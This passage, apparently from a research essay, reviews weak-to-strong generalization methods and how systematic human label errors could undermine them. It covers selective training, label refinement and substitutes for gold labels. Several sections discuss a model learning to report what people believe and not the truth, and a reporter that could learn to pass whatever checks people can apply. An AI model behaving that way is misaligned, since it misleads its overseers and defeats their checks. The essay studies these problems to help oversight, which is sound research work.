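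Burns and colleagues also found that larger language models copied their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but the supervisors were small models, which the large models had never learned to imitate. Future models will probably have learned a great deal about what people say, so they may copy human errors much more easily. The researchers acknowledge this difference and also note that their models had read human text on many of the test subjects, which may have made the correct answers unusually easy to draw out.

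A separate test with images reduces the second concern. A vision model that had never seen any category labels reached 64.2% accuracy after learning from an older model that was 56.6% accurate. It reached 74.9% with correct labels.

Correct labels helped even when they played a small role. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy on correct labels peaked recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping by agreement with weak labels. In another test, a linear classifier trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy with the original model's features and 78% after the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. If a user's gold labels are systematically wrong on some questions, the user cannot count on either gain for those questions.

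*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies biased supervision more directly. Its example is telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. A weak model can confuse the animal with the background, so the share of unusual pictures in its training data, such as cows in deserts, matters. Liu, Dong and Lei prove that if this share is the same in the pool of pictures the weak model labels for the strong model, the strong model outperforms its supervisor once it has enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the strong model may not outperform its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the squared difference between the shares grows.

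The proposed remedy is to retrain the strong model on the examples it is most confident about. This consistently improved results across ten pairs of models when the shares differed widely. But the theory assumes that the labels used to train the supervisor have only random errors. The bias comes from having too few pictures of camels in pastures, not from people mistaking those camels for cows. If people did make that mistake, the strong model could be confident in wrong answers.

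### Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization

To limit the harm from wrong weak labels, Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a strong model to predict whether it already knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the model learns from its own answer. Otherwise it learns from the weak label, adjusted slightly towards those of similar questions.

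The tests used questions about science (SciQ), short passages (BoolQ) and everyday situations (CosmosQA). The strong model had 14 billion parameters and the weak one 1.8 billion.

| Method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 83.8% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Strong model, all weak labels | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Best competing method | 89.6% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Selective method | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
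| Strong model, correct labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

The selective method was best on all three, although its lead on BoolQ was less than 0.1 percentage points. With GPT-2, a much weaker supervisor, it reached 68.6% on BoolQ, while the loss that rewards confidence reached only 62.2%. GPT-2 itself scored 64.9%, so rewarding a model's confidence in its own answers can leave it less accurate than its supervisor.

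This method uses correct answers to train the weak model, to score the tests, and to teach the strong model which questions it can answer correctly. For this last purpose, Lang and colleagues compared the strong model's answers with the answer key of ARC, a set of school science questions. The trust network of Uzunoğlu and colleagues needs correct answers in the same way.

If the trusted labels contain a systematic human error, this safeguard would have the opposite effect. When the model repeats the error, its answer matches the trusted label and counts as known, so the model would learn to train on the error. When the model answers correctly, its answer counts as not known, so it would learn to defer to the weak label. The predicted probability that the model knows the answer would then measure its agreement with people.

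The predictor also has to work on questions without reliable answers after being trained on questions that have them. When Lang and colleagues trained it on ARC, its AUC for telling answerable questions from the rest was 0.89 on SciQ but 0.48 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Random guessing gives 0.50. Training on GSM8K itself raised the AUC there to only 0.69. The method seems to transfer well between similar subjects, but training on science questions did not help with mathematics.

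### An error that refinement cannot remove

Instead of choosing between labels, a strong model can rewrite the weak ones. In *label refinement*, it sees a question together with some weakly labelled examples and writes a new answer, which then serves as a training label. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove that both this method and direct training on weak labels can leave an error that no amount of data removes. The proof makes several assumptions:

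- Every answer comes from one of a fixed number of hidden *concepts*, such as different personas or ways of solving a problem.
- The strong model already gives the right answers within each concept but uses the concepts in the wrong proportions.
- The weak labels follow the right proportions, but the answers within each concept are biased.
- The strong model does not know exactly what this bias is.
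- The questions have the same distribution before and after the change in proportions.

For direct training, the proof covers regression, where the biases of the weak labels and of the strong model's original data set a lower limit on the error. Mixing two biased sources generally gives a biased result, whatever the proportions.

For refinement, the error comes from misreading the examples. Let q(k′) be the proportion in which concept k′ should occur for a given question, and P(k | k′) the probability that the strong model infers concept k from examples of concept k′. The refined labels then use concept k in the proportion

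Σₖ′ P(k | k′) q(k′)

Suppose a model has two personas and should always use the polite one. If it recognizes that persona from the examples 90% of the time, a tenth of the refined labels come from the wrong persona. Refining labels for a million questions instead of a thousand gives a more precise estimate of this error rate but doesn't lower it. Better examples can reduce the error but usually don't eliminate it.

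The error is irreducible only for these two methods. Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that converges to the right answer. It separates the strong model's answers and the weak labels into concepts, matches the two sets of concepts, and then combines the strong model's answers with the proportions found in the weak labels. They tested a simple version on teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona. Training on weak labels made the model less accurate, and refinement kept it accurate but transferred the persona only partly. The new procedure kept the model accurate and transferred the persona. They say it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where the concepts are much harder to separate.

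Even this procedure works only if the bias is moderate. Each weak concept must resemble its own counterpart more than any other, and shared human mistakes can break this condition. If the two concepts are "report the truth" and "report what people believe", human labels with a blind spot match the second better, so the procedure would learn the human simulator.

The assumptions also limit how widely the result applies. Under different theoretical assumptions about how the weak and strong models differ, training directly on weak labels can succeed. Still, the proof shows that good results from refinement on one task do not guarantee that more data will close the remaining gap.

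### Substitutes for human gold labels

All of these methods need a source of truth that does not repeat the human labellers' mistakes. Several are available, but each misses some kinds of error.

| Source of labels | Errors it can expose | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | An invalid step that every expert accepts | A formal statement that does not match the question |
| Later outcome | A shared misjudgement that affects what happens | Mistakes about options nobody tried |
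| Easier task with a sure answer | Failure to apply what people can verify | Failures that appear only on harder tasks |
| Consistency test | Answers that contradict each other | A false account without contradictions |
| Independent judge | A blind spot that the judge does not have | A blind spot that everyone has |
| Label that expresses doubt | A mistake that the annotator suspects | A confident mistake |

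A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so expert opinion cannot affect the result. But someone has to translate the claim into formal language, and if they make a mistake, the checker can accept a proof of the wrong claim. Many of the programming tests that OpenAI audited had a similar flaw, because they required something that the task description did not. Formal proofs are stricter than tests, since they cover every case instead of a few, but they don't prevent this kind of error. They are available only for mathematics and some software, so a trusted set made up of them may be a poor guide to other questions in the pool.

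**Later outcomes.** A user can wait to see whether a patient recovers or a research project succeeds. Outcomes are often noisy, but the noise averages out. If the better of two projects gives the better result only 60% of the time, 25 outcomes provide as much information as one certain label. If all experts are wrong about a question, those 25 outcomes are more informative than any number of expert opinions.

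The outcomes of options that people rejected are unknown unless someone tries a random few of them. Outcomes also have to measure the right thing. In the vault example, the camera footage is an outcome, but a thief who tampers with the camera can make the footage look as if nothing is wrong.

People can restrict the trusted set to questions they are certain about and hope that the model generalizes to harder ones. This removes most wrong labels, but the remaining labels cannot be used to distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator, because both give the same answers to such questions.

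The evidence on harder questions is mixed. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correctly solved chess puzzles rated below a difficulty cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1,300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or more, but on puzzles above 2,000 they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on the easiest questions often did well, although one of these tests was preliminary and relied on GPT-4's difficulty ratings.

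**Consistency tests.** Two situations may be almost identical except that people can see the tampering in only one. A human simulator reports a theft only in that one, so comparing its two answers can expose it. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing such contradictions, since giving consistent false answers across many situations may take more computation than telling the truth. They worry that a reporter could learn to pass whatever checks people can apply, but they consider this objection far from conclusive, so a suitable set of checks may exist.

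Consistency between similar questions is a weaker test, because people tend to make the same mistake on similar questions. In the selective method by Lang and colleagues, the neighbours can also move a label by at most a tenth of the distance between the two classes, so they can reverse only weak labels that were almost undecided. Leaving out this adjustment lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points.

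**Independent judges.** A judge does not have to be very accurate to reveal mistakes that the weak and trusted labels share. In the earlier example, where the weak labels are 80% right and the trusted labels are 90% right, a judge who is right 70% of the time can help if the judge's errors are unrelated to those in the labels.

| Errors of the weak and trusted labels | Judge agrees with the label when the two match | Judge agrees with the trusted label when they differ |
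|---|---|---|
| Independent | 69% | 58% |
| Every trusted error repeats a weak one | 66% | 70% |

When errors are independent, matching labels are more reliable than disputed ones, and the judge agrees with them more often. When errors are shared, this order reverses. On 1,000 questions, the labels would differ at least 100 times, which is usually enough to distinguish 58% from 70%. But if the judge shares the blind spot, the 66% becomes 73% and the warning disappears.

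Independence therefore matters more than accuracy, and is harder to establish. A chess program that calculates moves is a good candidate for an independent source, and Stockfish exposed imperfect answers in the puzzles used by Uzunoğlu and colleagues. A language model is a weaker candidate because it learned from people. A person who planned the tampering knows something that other observers don't, but can only plan what humans can understand.

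**Letting annotators express doubt.** Annotators can give a probability or decline to answer. Suppose they would get 10 of 100 questions wrong. If they decline 20 questions, including 8 of those 10, the error rate among the remaining labels falls from 10% to 2.5%. If their doubts are unrelated to their mistakes, it stays at 10%. The declined questions also leave gaps in the trusted set.

Christiano and colleagues propose a loss that compares the model's answer with an alternative and penalizes the model only if a person is confident that its answer is clearly worse. An honest model is then not penalized for disagreeing with a person's guess. They also suggest training an AI critic to point out how a person might be mistaken, so that people become unsure where they would have been confidently wrong.

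They think such care could bring confident errors down to about one in a billion. That seems optimistic, since about a quarter of the questions in one expert-written exam needed a change to the wording or answer, although those questions were very hard and the experts had little reason to express doubt. The critic must also point out errors even when they benefit the model it is helping to train.

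If only a few wrong labels remain, a user may find them by checking which ones change the model's behaviour most when removed. This works best when the rest of the data support the correct labels. If the weak pool contains the same mistake, the wrong trusted labels match thousands of others, so removing any one of them changes almost nothing.
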